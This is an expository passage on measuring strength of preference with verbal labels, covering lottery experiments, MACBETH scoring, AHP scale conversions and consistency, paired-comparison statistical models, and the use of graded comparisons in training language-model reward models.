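Participants used the four grades very unevenly. In 52 of the 100 choices, which covered 17 pairs of lotteries per person, "slightly better" accounted for 57 per cent of the averaged answers, "better" for 25, "much better" for 8 and "very much better" for 10. If a decision maker used four labels in these proportions for 45 improvements, about 371 comparisons would stay tied, more than the 315 if three labels were used equally often. The proportions depend on the task, though. Many of the lotteries were close in value, and averaging the answers of someone who switched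 between lotteries pulls the result towards "slightly better".

The answers were also unstable. When people saw one of the pairs with an obviously better lottery a second time, in a session of less than an hour, their grade changed by about 0.85 of a step on average. It changed more for large improvements than for small ones.

Butler and colleagues based payment only on which lottery a participant chose, so nobody had a financial reason to report the strength of a preference accurately. They argue that people took the task seriously anyway, since participants used the whole bar and gave answers that followed the size of the improvements. They had tried measuring preference strength in money, which would have allowed them to pay for accuracy, but the amounts disagreed systematically with people's choices. Removing the captions didn't produce much finer answers, because many people used only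 some of the points on an 11-point scale without captions.

Another limitation is that the participants compared lotteries, so their answers mix the value of the prizes with their attitude to risk. The experiment shows that people can grade preferences meaningfully, but it doesn't show how accurately they would grade preferences between outcomes they were sure to get, such as flats.

### Wording the question

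The question should ask how much better one option is and make clear that this is different from how sure the decision maker is. In the lottery experiment, 1,359 of the 13,800 answers were at the very end of the bar, and 883 of these were for pairs in which one lottery was obviously better. Some participants were probably reporting how certain they were rather than how much better the lottery was. The tenant could make the same mistake with flats A and B, since she is certain that A is better even if the balcony matters little to her. In later studies, Butler and colleagues found that it helped to introduce the distinction with an example.

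The wording should also refer to differences rather than ratios. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Scale Sensitivity in the AHP* (Vrolijk and Huizingh, 1996) explains that Saaty's method treats a judgement that one option is slightly preferable as meaning that it is twice as preferable. A larger difference can have a smaller ratio. If four options are worth 9, 6, 2 and 1, the step from 6 to 9 is larger than the step from 1 to 2, but 9 is only one and a half times 6, while 2 is twice 1. An analyst who wants difference comparisons can borrow Saaty's words, but should attach them to the question "how much better?" rather than "how many times as good?".

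The order of the labels has to be obvious from their wording. "Better" is a poor label for the second of four grades, since whichever option a person prefers is better by definition. "Clearly better" avoids the problem. Showing the whole list at once, with the grades numbered, also helps, because the decision maker has to know which stronger labels are available before she can use a weaker one properly. Butler and colleagues anchored their 11-point scale by telling people that the top stood for the difference between the best and the worst lottery. The analyst can do the same with labels by first asking about the step from the worst consequence to the best and giving it the top label.

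### When no single label fits

A decision maker who finds two consequences equally good needs a way to say so. De Beuckelaer and colleagues used odd numbers of points so that nobody could split them evenly, but they point out that this can lead indifferent people to contradict themselves. Suppose a person finds three brands equally good and picks at random in each of the three pairs. Two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle, so she has a one in four chance of contradicting herself even if she misjudges nothing. In an earlier consumer survey in 14 countries, which also used a forced choice, 28 per cent of respondents gave at least one cycle, though some may have had real preferences and applied them inconsistently.

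However, answering "equal" restricts the respondent's other answers more than it may seem to. If A and B are equally good, then moving from any third option to A must be exactly as great an improvement as moving from it to B. The second tenant called A very weakly better than B, A very strongly better than D, and B only strongly better than D. If she had called A and B "equal" because the balcony hardly matters to her, no utilities would have fitted all three answers, since she graded A and B differently against D. The list should therefore include a grade for very small differences, and the analyst should word the "equal" option as "exactly as good" rather than "about the same".

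People may also say "equal" when they mean that they can't compare two consequences. The analyst can check by adding a small bonus to one of them. If the tenant is torn between two flats because she finds them equally good, taking £10 off the rent of one should make her prefer it. If she is still torn, she can't compare them, and the analyst should accept that answer without pressing her for a grade.

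Sometimes a respondent knows which flat is better but can't say by how much, and gives the label c. With 45 improvements, one such answer removes 44 comparisons. Five remove 210, which is more than are lost through ties when six labels are used equally often. The ranking restores some of these comparisons, but the analyst should still keep this option for real doubt.

Often she is hesitating only between two neighbouring labels, and a range such as "strong or very strong" then loses much less information. The analyst ranks one improvement above another only if its lowest possible label is higher than the other's highest. These comparisons are all correct as long as each range contains the right label. If six labels are used equally often, an improvement with an exact label ties with six or seven others. One with a two-label range can't be ranked against about 14 others, and one marked "better,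 but I can't say how much" can't be ranked against any of the other 44. If the second tenant had answered "strong or very strong" for B over D, the analyst would have lost only the comparison with A over D, which the ranking supplies anyway.

Letting people answer with a range of labels also makes it safer to offer a long list. Someone who can't tell "weak" from "very weak" can give both, so the scale doesn't have to be made coarser for people who can tell them apart.

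### One word, different sizes

People interpret the same label very differently. Ahmed and Kilic describe an experiment by Pöyhönen and colleagues in which 61 people adjusted the heights of two bars until one looked "moderately", "strongly" or "very strongly" larger than the other. On average they made the taller bar 1.30, 2.02 and 3.65 times as high. The spread around these averages was 0.24, 0.52 and 1.89, so one person's "very strongly larger" could be smaller than another's "strongly larger". Agreement is unlikely to be better for preferences between flats, because bar heights are visible and easier to judge. *A Comparison of Verbal and Numerical Judgements in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Huizingh and Vrolijk, 1996) refers to "overwhelming evidence" that people give the same verbal expressions very different numerical meanings.

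These differences do little harm within one person's answers, because the labelling rule uses only the order of the labels. The tenant's "much" can begin at a small improvement or a large one, as long as it begins at the same place throughout. Butler and colleagues likewise assume that each person applies the captions with some consistency, not that everyone reads them alike.

When an analyst combines labels from several people, the labels can conflict even if everyone has the same utilities. Suppose the first tenant has a partner who shares her utilities for the four flats (1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0) but uses strong words more sparingly, saying "clearly" for improvements that she calls "much". She calls B much better than C, a difference of 0.5. He calls A clearly better than C, a difference of 0.7. Each answer is consistent with that person's other labels. But if the couple split the questions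 to save time and the analyst treats their answers as one set, "much" ranks above "clearly", so the step from C to B must be greater than the step from C to A. No utilities can satisfy this and also make A better than B.

Pooling can also go wrong without any visible contradiction. Suppose one partner calls flat A much better than flat B, and the other calls B slightly better than A. The analyst could wrongly conclude that A suits the couple best if the first partner uses "much" freely and the second says "slightly" about things that matter a great deal. Giving everyone the same anchor doesn't solve this, because the step from the worst flat to the best may matter more to one partner than to the other. The analyst should therefore build a separate preference system for each person. Averages over large groups are less affected, since generous and sparing uses of a word partly cancel out. The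 between-group results of Butler and colleagues depend on this cancelling, because they assigned people to the two groups at random.

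## Checking the labels for consistency and converting them to numbers

Labels are consistent if at least one utility function satisfies every order they imply. An analyst can test this with a linear program, a calculation that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible within limits set by linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are a score v between 0 and 1 for each consequence and a margin m. The analyst computes the largest m that meets three conditions:

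- If a is better than b, then v(a) − v(b) ≥ m.
- If a and b are equally good, then v(a) = v(b).
- If the pair (a, b) has a higher grade than the pair (c, d), then [v(a) − v(b)] − [v(c) − v(d)] ≥ m.

A margin of 0 is always possible, because the analyst can give every consequence the same score. If the largest possible margin is above 0, the labels are consistent, and the scores that give that margin are one set of utilities that fits them. If the largest possible margin is 0, no utility function fits the labels.

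The second tenant gave few enough answers to test by hand. The step from B to A ("very weak") must be at least m. The step from C to B ("moderate") has a higher grade, so it must be at least 2m, and the step from C to A is then at least 3m. That step is also "moderate", so the step from D to C ("strong") must be at least 4m. The three single steps add up to at most 1, so m can be as large as 1/7. Her labels are consistent, and scores of 1 for A, 6/7 for B, 4/7 for C and 0 for D fit them.

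### Where conflicts come from

The simplest conflict is a cycle in the ranking. Changing the strength labels can't remove a cycle, because a cycle doesn't depend on how strong the preferences are. The decision maker has to reverse one of the preferences that form it.

Labels can also conflict with the ranking. Suppose a tenant ranks the flats A, B, C and calls A strongly better than B but only moderately better than C. Since C ranks below B, A's advantage over C must be greater than its advantage over B, yet it has the lower grade. An analyst can spot such conflicts by arranging the labels in a table with the flats in ranked order. The grades should never fall from left to right along a row or from bottom to top in a column.

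Some sets of labels pass both checks and still fit no utility function. A third tenant, who also ranks the flats A, B, C, D, gives these answers:

| | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | weak (2) | moderate (3) | very strong (5) |
| B | | moderate (3) | strong (4) |
| C | | | very weak (1) |

She grades the step from B to A above the step from D to C, and the step from D to B above the step from C to A. But the whole distance from D to A equals D to B plus B to A, and it also equals C to A plus D to C. Both parts of the first sum are greater than their counterparts in the second, so the distance would have to be greater than itself. With four consequences and no ties in the ranking, a conflict among labels alone always has this form. In longer lists, conflicts can involve longer chains of comparisons, which are hard to find without the linear program.

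The third tenant can remove the conflict by moving one label by one grade, and there are four ways to do it:

- Lower A over B from "weak" to "very weak".
- Raise C over D from "very weak" to "weak".
- Lower B over D from "strong" to "moderate".
- Raise A over C from "moderate" to "strong".

The analyst shouldn't choose among these changes, because the choice affects the result. After either of the first two, the remaining labels imply that D to C is the greater improvement, so curing the damp matters more to her than the balcony, while either of the last two implies the reverse. It's better to ask her which improvement is greater and then let her pick one of the two changes that agree with her answer.

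M-MACBETH, the software for the method, checks each judgement as the decision maker enters it. Bana e Costa explains that when the software detects a conflict, it uses mathematical programming to suggest ways of resolving it. An early warning is convenient, but it draws attention to the latest judgement, and the mistake may be in an earlier one.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the labels are right. Suppose the second tenant had got one label wrong by a single grade. With six grades, she could do this in eleven ways without calling A and B equal. Only four of these errors produce a conflict, and in all four a longer step gets a lower grade than a shorter step inside it. The other seven would go unnoticed. For instance, her answers would still be consistent if she called A extremely better than D, or B only weakly better than C.

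### The MACBETH program

MACBETH uses a different linear program to turn consistent labels into a single set of scores. In addition to a score for each consequence, it has a threshold sₖ for each grade k from 1 to 6, which marks where that grade begins. The program minimises the score of the best consequence, subject to these constraints:

- The worst consequence scores 0, and equally good consequences have equal scores.
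- If x is better than y by grade k, then sₖ + ½ ≤ v(x) − v(y) ≤ sₖ₊₁ − ½. The top grade has no upper limit.
- The first threshold, s₁, is ½, and each later threshold is at least 1 above the one before.

A linear program can't contain a strict condition such as "greater than", so the halves keep every step at least half a unit from the thresholds. Steps with different grades then differ by at least 1, which stops the scale from shrinking to zero. If a decision maker hesitates between two grades, the analyst uses the lower limit of the lower grade and the upper limit of the higher one.

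Bana e Costa solves the program by hand for the second tenant's labels. The first attempt gives each single step the number of its grade, so B to A is 1, C to B is 3 and D to C is 4. The step from C to A is then 1 + 3 = 4, the same as the step from D to C. But C to A is only "moderate" and D to C is "strong", so D to C has to rise to 5. The step from D to B becomes 3 + 5 = 8 and the step from D to A becomes 9, which agrees with all the labels. The scores are therefore

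v(A) = 9, v(B) = 8, v(C) = 5, v(D) = 0.

No smaller top score is possible. The step from B to A must be at least 1. The step from C to B must be at least 3, because the thresholds leave room for "very weak" and "weak" below "moderate". The step from D to C must be at least 5, because it must exceed the sum of the other two steps by at least 1.

The solution also gives each word a range of numbers. "Moderate" covers 3 to 4, "strong" covers 5 to 8, and "very strong" begins at 9. These ranges depend on the tenant's answers, so another person's "strong" could cover a single number.

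### One scale among many

Divided by 9, the flats' scores are 1, 0.89, 0.56 and 0. The consistency test produced 1, 0.86, 0.57 and 0 from the same labels, because the MACBETH program leaves a gap for "weak", a grade this tenant never used, and the test does not. Scores of 100, 99, 90 and 0 would also satisfy every order in her labels. Minimising the top score gives small, convenient numbers, but nothing she said favours them over the others.

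This is easy to overlook in the first tenant's case. She called A slightly better than B, C clearly better than D, and the better flat in each of the other four pairs much better. The program gives the steps from B to A, D to C and C to B their minimum sizes of 1, 2 and 3, which puts A, B, C and D at 1, 0.83, 0.33 and 0. The scores for B and C are very close to the 0.8 and 0.3 she gave when asked for probabilities. But someone who valued B at 0.97 and C at 0.1 could have given the same labels, and the program would have assigned her the same scores.

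Minimizing the top score doesn't always determine all the other scores. In a six-option example from Bana e Costa and colleagues, one option can score anything from 6 to 7 while the top score stays at its minimum. MACBETH uses the midpoint, and the decision maker is then asked to adjust the scale.

To help with the adjustment, the software shows how far each score can move while the others stay fixed. If the second tenant's A stays at 9 and D at 0, B can lie anywhere between 7 and 9, and C anywhere between 4.5 and 7, without breaking the order of her grades. These intervals may not hold if both scores move at once. Moving B to 7.2 and C to 6.8 would make the step from C to B smaller than the step from B to A, which contradicts her labels.

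The tenant adjusts the scores by comparing the differences between them. On the initial scale, the step from D to C is 5 and the step from C to A is 4. She might object that the step from D to C, which cures the damp, is worth twice as much to her as the step from C to A. The analyst could then raise C to 6, which makes the steps 6 and 3 and still fits all her labels. "Twice as much" is new information, because her labels only established that one step was greater than the other. Turning that order into a cardinal scale requires judgements like this one. If she approves the initial scores without thinking about the sizes of the steps, those sizes still come from the program.

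The initial scores may also influence what she says. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) describes this problem in methods that ask people to score the importance of several criteria. If the least important criterion starts at 10 points, people tend to answer in multiples of ten, such as 10, 20, 40 and 70. If the most important starts at 100, the same people may answer 70, 80, 90 and 100. The top criterion gets seven times the weight of the bottom one in the first case and less than one and a half times in the second. An analyst could guard against this by asking the tenant how the two improvements compare before showing her any scores.

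### Giving each word a fixed number

Saaty's method, the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), assigns a number to each word in advance and treats that number as a ratio. "Moderate" is 3, "strong" is 5, "very strong" is 7 and "extreme" is 9, with even numbers for the grades in between. If a decision maker calls B moderately better than C, the analyst records B as three times as good as C and C as one third as good as B. The scores, called priorities, are an average of all these ratios.

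Researchers have proposed many other conversions. If x is the number on Saaty's scale, the power scale uses x² and the geometric scale uses 2ˣ⁻¹, which doubles the ratio with each one-point increase in x. Lootsma defends geometric scales in *Scale Sensitivity and Rank Preservation in a Multiplicative Variant of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, arguing that people in many unrelated fields divide quantities such as prices into categories that grow by a constant factor.

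Salo and Hämäläinen (1996), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, proposed balanced scales to spread priorities more evenly than Saaty's scale does. With two options and a ratio of r, the better option gets a share r/(1 + r) of the total priority. Moving from 1 to 2 on Saaty's scale raises this share from 50 to 67 per cent, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it only from 89 to 90. Their nine-grade version raises the share by five percentage points per grade, from 50 to 90 per cent. According to BPMSG, a website on the AHP, the spacing is even only when there are two items to compare. The inverse linear scale, which converts grade x to 9/(10 − x), makes the reciprocals of the ratios evenly spaced instead.

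The next table shows five conversions of the second tenant's words, with her "very weak" treated as the grade between "equal" and "moderate". Each flat's priority is the fourth root of the product of its four ratios to the flats, including itself. With Saaty's numbers, flat A has the ratios 1, 2, 3 and 7, whose product is 42, so its priority is 2.55. The last two columns rescale the priorities so that A is 1 and D is 0.

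| Conversion | Very weak | Moderate | Strong | Very strong | Flat B | Flat C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Saaty) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Power | 4 | 9 | 25 | 49 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Geometric | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Balanced | 1.22 | 1.5 | 2.33 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Inverse linear | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.8 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Flat C ranges from a tenth of the way up the scale to more than halfway, although the words are the same in every row. All five conversions also make the step from B to A larger than the step from C to B, even though the tenant called the first "very weak" and the second "moderate". This can happen because a larger difference can have a smaller ratio.

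Calling this an error in the AHP would be unfair, because the tenant was describing differences and might have chosen other words if the analyst had asked for ratios. The priorities in the first row, read as ratios, do follow the order of her labels. But a ratio between two flats has no clear meaning on a scale without a natural zero, so Salo and Hämäläinen recommend treating each comparison as a ratio between two differences in value. The analyst would ask, for example, how many times greater the improvement from D to B is than the improvement from D to C. This question is clear, but answering it requires much more from the tenant than choosing a label.

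### Consistency in the AHP

The AHP has its own consistency check, which is stricter than the one for labels in some ways and looser in others. If A is twice as good as B, and B is three times as good as C, then A should be exactly six times as good as C. When all the ratios agree in this way, the largest eigenvalue of the n × n table of ratios, λ, equals n. Otherwise it is larger, and the consistency index is

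CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1).

Dividing the index by its average for randomly filled tables gives the consistency ratio. By convention, analysts accept a ratio below 0.1.

This check can penalise someone whose preferences are perfectly coherent. If she considers A four times as good as B and B five times as good as C, she needs a 20 for A over C, but Saaty's scale stops at 9. The result also depends on how the labels are converted to numbers. Hayashi (1999), in *Rethinking Weight Elicitation for Analytic Hierarchies*, calculated the average index for random tables with four items as 0.89 on Saaty's scale and 0.44 on the balanced scale. With those averages, the second tenant's labels give a consistency ratio of about 0.06 on Saaty's scale and 0.02 on the balanced scale, so the same answers seem more consistent on the balanced scale.

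An acceptable consistency ratio doesn't guarantee that the priorities preserve the order of the judgements either. Suppose a decision maker compares five options and judges that the first beats the others by 2, 3, 5 and 9, the second beats the later ones by 2, 4 and 9, the third beats the last two by 2 and 8, and the fourth beats the fifth by 7. The consistency ratio is about 0.05. The AHP's usual method, which takes the priorities from the eigenvector that belongs to λ, gives 0.426, 0.281, 0.165, 0.101 and 0.027. These priorities make the first option 4.2 times as good as the fourth, and the fourth 3.7 times as good as the fifth, but the decision maker judged these ratios to be 5 and 7. Other priorities would have preserved the order of all ten judgements.

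Bana e Costa and Vansnick (2008) based a general criticism of the method on this kind of reversal, and proposed that priorities should always preserve the order of the judgements. A working paper from the Helsinki School of Economics, *Setting "condition of order preservation" requirements for the priority vector estimate in AHP*, replies that the reversals come from inconsistent judgements and not from the method of calculation. The reply is reasonable if 5 and 7 are rough estimates of real ratios, because an average may then correct a poor estimate. It is much weaker if the decision maker only chose words, because the order of the words is then the information she gave, and the priorities do not preserve it.

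### Which numbers fit the words

*An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements* (Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo, 1997) compared conversions using measurable quantities. In one task, participants adjusted the heights of bars, as Ahmed and Kilic describe. In another, they used the verbal expressions to compare the areas of figures with different shapes. The true ratios between the areas are known, so each conversion's estimates can be checked against them.

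Some alternative scales gave more accurate estimates than Saaty's and made the comparisons less inconsistent. One of these, the balanced scale, also reduced the spread between the largest and smallest weights. The average ratios that Ahmed and Kilic report for the bars also favor the balanced scale. For "moderately", "strongly" and "very strongly" larger, they are closer to its values of 1.5, 2.33 and 4 than to Saaty's 3, 5 and 7.

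However, the experiment's main finding was that the meaning of the words varied both between participants and with the items they were comparing, which counts against every fixed conversion. A scale that is right on average can therefore be wrong for a particular person, and a scale fitted to that person in one set of comparisons may not suit another.

Cavallo and Ishizaka (2022), in *Evaluating scales for pairwise comparisons*, ran a similar test with distances. They showed 66 architecture students in Naples maps marked with the distances to other cities, and asked them which of two cities was farther away and, in words, how much farther. The three sets of cities were in the surrounding region, in Italy and in Europe. After excluding 14 students who had made mistakes about which city was farther, they converted the others' words to numbers with eight scales. The table gives the average error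 for five of the scales as a factor, where 1 would be a perfect match and 2 means the numbers were typically twice or half the true ratio.

| Cities | Largest true ratio | Linear | Power | Geometric | Balanced | Inverse linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 2.1 | 2.14 | 6.63 | 4.40 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| Italy | 3.5 | 2.77 | 13.48 | 11.82 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| Europe | 12.4 | 2.27 | 9.76 | 10.44 | 1.84 | 1.80 |

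The inverse linear scale was the best match for 28 of the 52 remaining students in the first two sets and for 37 in the third. Saaty's scale was never the best match. However, the choice of cities favoured scales with small numbers, because most of the true ratios in each set were below 2. The students may also have answered "how much farther" by thinking of kilometres rather than ratios. The experiments give stronger grounds for doubting Saaty's numbers than for trusting any particular replacement.

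### Information nobody gave

Critics object that fixed conversions add information the decision maker never supplied. Hayashi lists this among the standard criticisms of the AHP, which derives ratio-scale weights from verbal statements that don't form a ratio scale. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) offers some direct evidence from an internet experiment in which 407 people, most of them students, weighed criteria for choosing between jobs they might take. Those who answered AHP questions used either Saaty's scale or the balanced one.

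People used the words in much the same way on both scales. "Strongly more important" made up 22 per cent of the answers on Saaty's scale, where it counted as 5, and 18 per cent on the balanced scale, where it counted as 2.33. People adjusted somewhat, choosing stronger expressions 30 per cent of the time on Saaty's scale and 45 per cent on the balanced scale. But the median answer was "strongly" on both, so a typical judgement was converted to a ratio more than twice as large for the group using Saaty's scale as for the other group. People did not seem to notice the difference. When they rated how well the final scores reflected their opinions, from 1 for very well to 5 for very badly, the average was about 2.6 with either scale.

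Defenders of the AHP answer that it asks for more comparisons than it needs. *The quality of priority ratios estimation in relation to a selected prioritization procedure* (2017) argues that a series of redundant judgements makes it possible to derive accurate priorities from words that are not very precise. Redundancy helps with random errors, because an answer that is too high can offset one that is too low, but it can't correct the conversion from words to numbers. If "strong" means about 2 to a tenant and the analyst enters 5 every time, averaging more of the tenant's answers will not bring the number down.

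Another defence is that the choice of scale makes little difference to the final decision. Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana (2025), in *Contribution of the ratio scale of expert judgments in the analytic hierarchy process*, simulated experts who were more likely to make mistakes when options were close in value. The balanced scale gave the best results and the power scale the worst. When the experts were guided only by words, the gap in expected performance between the two scales was under 8 per cent, which Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana interpret as a sign that the method is stable. Lootsma proved that, for geometric scales, changing the factor between grades stretches or shrinks the gaps between options but never changes their order, because the logarithms of the priorities are all proportional to the logarithm of that factor.

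These results are reassuring for someone who wants to know which option is best on a single criterion, but they are of little use for measuring preference strength. If the factor in the geometric scale falls from 2 to 1.41, the second tenant's flats keep their order, but C rises from 0.20 to 0.37. The analyst's choice of factor would then determine whether she should prefer C to a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of A and a 70 per cent chance of D.

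Treating words as ratios can also affect which option wins when there are several criteria. Suppose that, on two equally weighted criteria, X is best on the first and worst on the second, Y is the reverse, and Z is in the middle on both. If each step down divides the priority by r, the three priorities on a criterion are r, 1 and 1/r. X and Y each average (r + 1/r)/2, which is greater than Z's average of 1 whenever r is above 1, so Z, the compromise, always loses. If equal words meant equal differences, all three would tie. Ishizaka, Balkenborg and Kaplan (2009), in *Influence of aggregation and measurement scale on ranking a compromise alternative in AHP*, compared seven conversions on a choice between two extremes and a compromise. They suggested a logarithmic scale, whose smaller ratios give the compromise a better chance.

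Some researchers would fit the numbers to each person, for example by choosing those that make her answers as consistent as possible. Cavallo and Ishizaka doubt that this reveals what she meant, because inconsistency can also come from error, distraction or indecision. Fitting the numbers to known quantities, such as areas or distances, avoids that problem, but the findings of Pöyhönen and colleagues suggest that those numbers may not apply to flats.

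A similar objection applies to MACBETH, because the analyst also adds the unit gaps between grades and the minimised top score. But MACBETH's scores always agree with the order of the labels, and the software shows how far each score could move without breaking that agreement. The AHP's fixed numbers offer neither safeguard. An analyst who needs a single set of scores from labels about differences should therefore prefer the MACBETH scale, and have the decision maker judge the sizes of the steps before relying on them.

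## Labels from many or unreliable judges

The linear program that tests labels for consistency treats every answer as exact, but answers from many judges will almost certainly conflict. In the typewriter-ribbon experiment of 1958, 30 secretaries compared the first ribbon with the second. Seventeen preferred the first and eight the second, and four on each side called their preference strong. No utility function can agree with all of them. The analyst can treat the labels as data that depend partly on the utilities and partly on chance, and find the utilities that make the observed labels most probable.

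### A threshold for each label

Agresti describes a standard model for such data. All judges share the same utilities u, but random noise enters each comparison, so a judge who compares a with b perceives the difference u(a) − u(b) plus some error. The labels form one ordered list, from "b is much better" up to "a is much better", and each step k on the list has a threshold tₖ. The judge gives a label at step k or higher when the perceived difference exceeds tₖ. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal, then

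P(label at step k or higher) = 1/(1 + exp(−[u(a) − u(b) − tₖ])).

Suppose a list has four labels with thresholds at −2, 0 and 2, and a is better by 1. The chance that a judge calls a at least "better" is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. The chance of "much better" is 1/(1 + exp(1)), or 0.27. Subtraction gives the rest of the column, and the last column gives the chances for a larger difference.

| Label | Chance if a is better by 1 | Chance if a is better by 4 |
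|---|---|---|
| a is much better | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| a is better, but not much better | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| b is better, but not much better | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| b is much better | 0.05 | 0.002 |

In practice, the analyst knows neither the utilities nor the thresholds and estimates both from the labels. The zero of the utility scale is arbitrary. The noise sets its unit, so that when two options differ by 1, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time.

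From the secretaries' 300 labels, Agresti estimated thresholds of 0.37 for a mild preference, 0.83 for a moderate one and 2.40 for a strong one, so "moderate" covers a range more than three times as wide as "mild". The best ribbon was 1.94 above the worst on this scale, so the model predicts that 11.6 of the 30 secretaries would strongly prefer it to the worst, and 12 did.

However, 300 labels are too few to determine how far apart the words are. Agresti also fitted a model with evenly spaced labels. In that model, the odds that a mild preference between the same two ribbons favours the best one are 3.4 to 1. The odds for a moderate preference are the square of that, and those for a strong preference are the cube. Letting the spacing vary hardly improved the fit.

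The analyst can also attach margins of error to the estimates. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) proves that the estimates from several such models, including one with four labels, are approximately normally distributed in large samples. The usual calculation assumes that all the answers are independent, which is doubtful when one judge gives several. Agresti had 53 graduate students compare Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in pairs. Assuming independent answers, differences as large as those observed would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time if the drinks were equally good. Allowing for dependence between each student's answers raised the figure to about 18 per cent.

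### Differences from plain choices

The same model works when judges only say which option is better. There is then a single threshold, at 0, and if a wins a share p of the choices, turning the formula round gives

u(a) − u(b) = log(p/(1 − p)).

A 73 per cent share of wins means a difference of 1, and an 88 per cent share means a difference of 2. The analyst can therefore infer how much better a is from how often it wins, even though no judge reported the strength of their preference.

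*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives an example in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities in pairs, choosing where they would rather spend a term abroad. London beat Paris by 186 choices to 91, and 26 students had no preference. With normal instead of logistic noise, and each "no preference" counted as half a win for both sides, the estimates are 0.98 for London, 0.56 for Paris, 0.33 for both Barcelona and St. Gallen, 0.24 for Milan and 0 for Stockholm. The gap between London and Paris (0.42) is therefore larger than the gap between Paris and Milan (0.32).

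These differences depend on assumptions about the noise. If the noise has the same distribution for every pair, a higher winning share always means a greater difference, but how much greater depends on the distribution's shape. Suppose one option wins 75 per cent of its comparisons with a rival and another wins 99 per cent. The second difference is 4.2 times the first under logistic noise and 3.4 times under normal noise. If the noise were equally likely to take any value within a wide enough range, it would be about twice the first. The choice between logistic and normal noise matters less in closer contests. Agresti found that both fitted the ribbon data well and gave similar utilities after rescaling.

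If the noise varies from pair to pair, an analyst can get even the order of the differences wrong. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that choices reveal a difference only relative to the noise, because doubling both leaves every winning share unchanged. For example, the first tenant's utilities put flat A above B by 0.2 and B above C by 0.5, but A and B are easier to compare because they differ only by a balcony. If the noise has a scale of 0.1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, A beats B 88 per cent of the time and B beats C only 73 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumed equal noise would wrongly conclude that the tenant's preference for A over B was stronger than the preference for B over C.

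With many judges, the noise also includes real differences in taste. If every tenant slightly preferred a flat with a balcony to one without, the flat with the balcony would win every comparison, and the model would estimate an infinite gap between them. If half the tenants strongly preferred one flat and the other half slightly preferred its rival, the model would score the two flats equally.

### What labels add

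Labels make each answer more informative, especially when one option is clearly better. With the thresholds of −2, 0 and 2, and if the analyst already knows them, 100 labels measure a difference of 1 about as precisely as 148 plain choices, and a difference of 4 about as precisely as 600. At a difference of 4, the better option wins 98 per cent of the time, so another win adds little information, but judges still split between "better" and "much better". Even if every judge prefers a, the estimate stays finite as long as some don't give it the top label.

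More importantly, labels can separate the difference from the noise. Suppose that "much better" begins at a difference of 0.4 for every pair of flats. With the noise from the example above, the tenant would call A much better than B 12 per cent of the time, and B much better than C 55 per cent of the time. The labels therefore rank the two improvements correctly, which the plain choices did not. An analyst who knows the threshold can calculate both the difference and the noise for each pair from how often the tenant chooses the better flat and how often the tenant calls it much better.

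This works only if the threshold is the same difference for every pair. If the tenant says "much better" when she is very sure, the threshold rises and falls with the noise, and her labels have the same ambiguity as her choices.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models collect many labelled comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as, for instance, "significantly", "slightly" or "negligibly" better. A reward model, usually itself a language model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a score, which serves as its utility. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly. Annotators often see only one pair of answers per prompt, so developers cannot count how often each answer wins, and the reward model has to generalise from other prompts.

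The usual training method is the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic model for plain choices that ignores the strength of the preference. Developers who wanted to use the labels first assigned numbers to them, much as Saaty's method does. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three such schemes.

| Scheme | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better |
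|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, tried for Llama 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight, proposed for the HelpSteer2 data | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Target probability | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

A margin m changes the penalty for a comparison from −log P(s) to −log P(s − m), where s is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's and P(s) is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). For a lead of 3, a margin of 3 raises the penalty from 0.05 to 0.69, the same as for a tie without a margin, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

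A weight instead multiplies the penalty, which makes a comparison count for more without specifying how large the lead should be. A target probability specifies the lead, which is 2.9 for a probability of 0.95 and 1.1 for 0.75.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that an earlier project used 10, 3 and 1 for "much better", "better" and "slightly better". Nothing in the labels supports these particular numbers. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades, merged the top two and discarded comparisons given the other two.

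Liu and colleagues proposed defining the labels numerically in advance. The instructions would tell annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would prefer the answer. If the labels match these shares on average, a finer scale should reduce the risk that the reward model learns random quirks of its training data. They trained two small models, with 1 and 2 billion parameters, on four kinds of feedback. Accuracy on RewardBench, a separate set of test comparisons, rose as the feedback became more detailed.

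| Feedback | 1-billion model | 2-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three labels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five labels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Liu and colleagues generated these labels from the scores of a larger reward model, in a way that guaranteed the match with the shares. The experiment therefore shows what ideal labels could contribute, which may differ from what human annotators' labels contribute. Their definition also measures agreement rather than strength, since an answer that everyone slightly prefers would have to get the top label.

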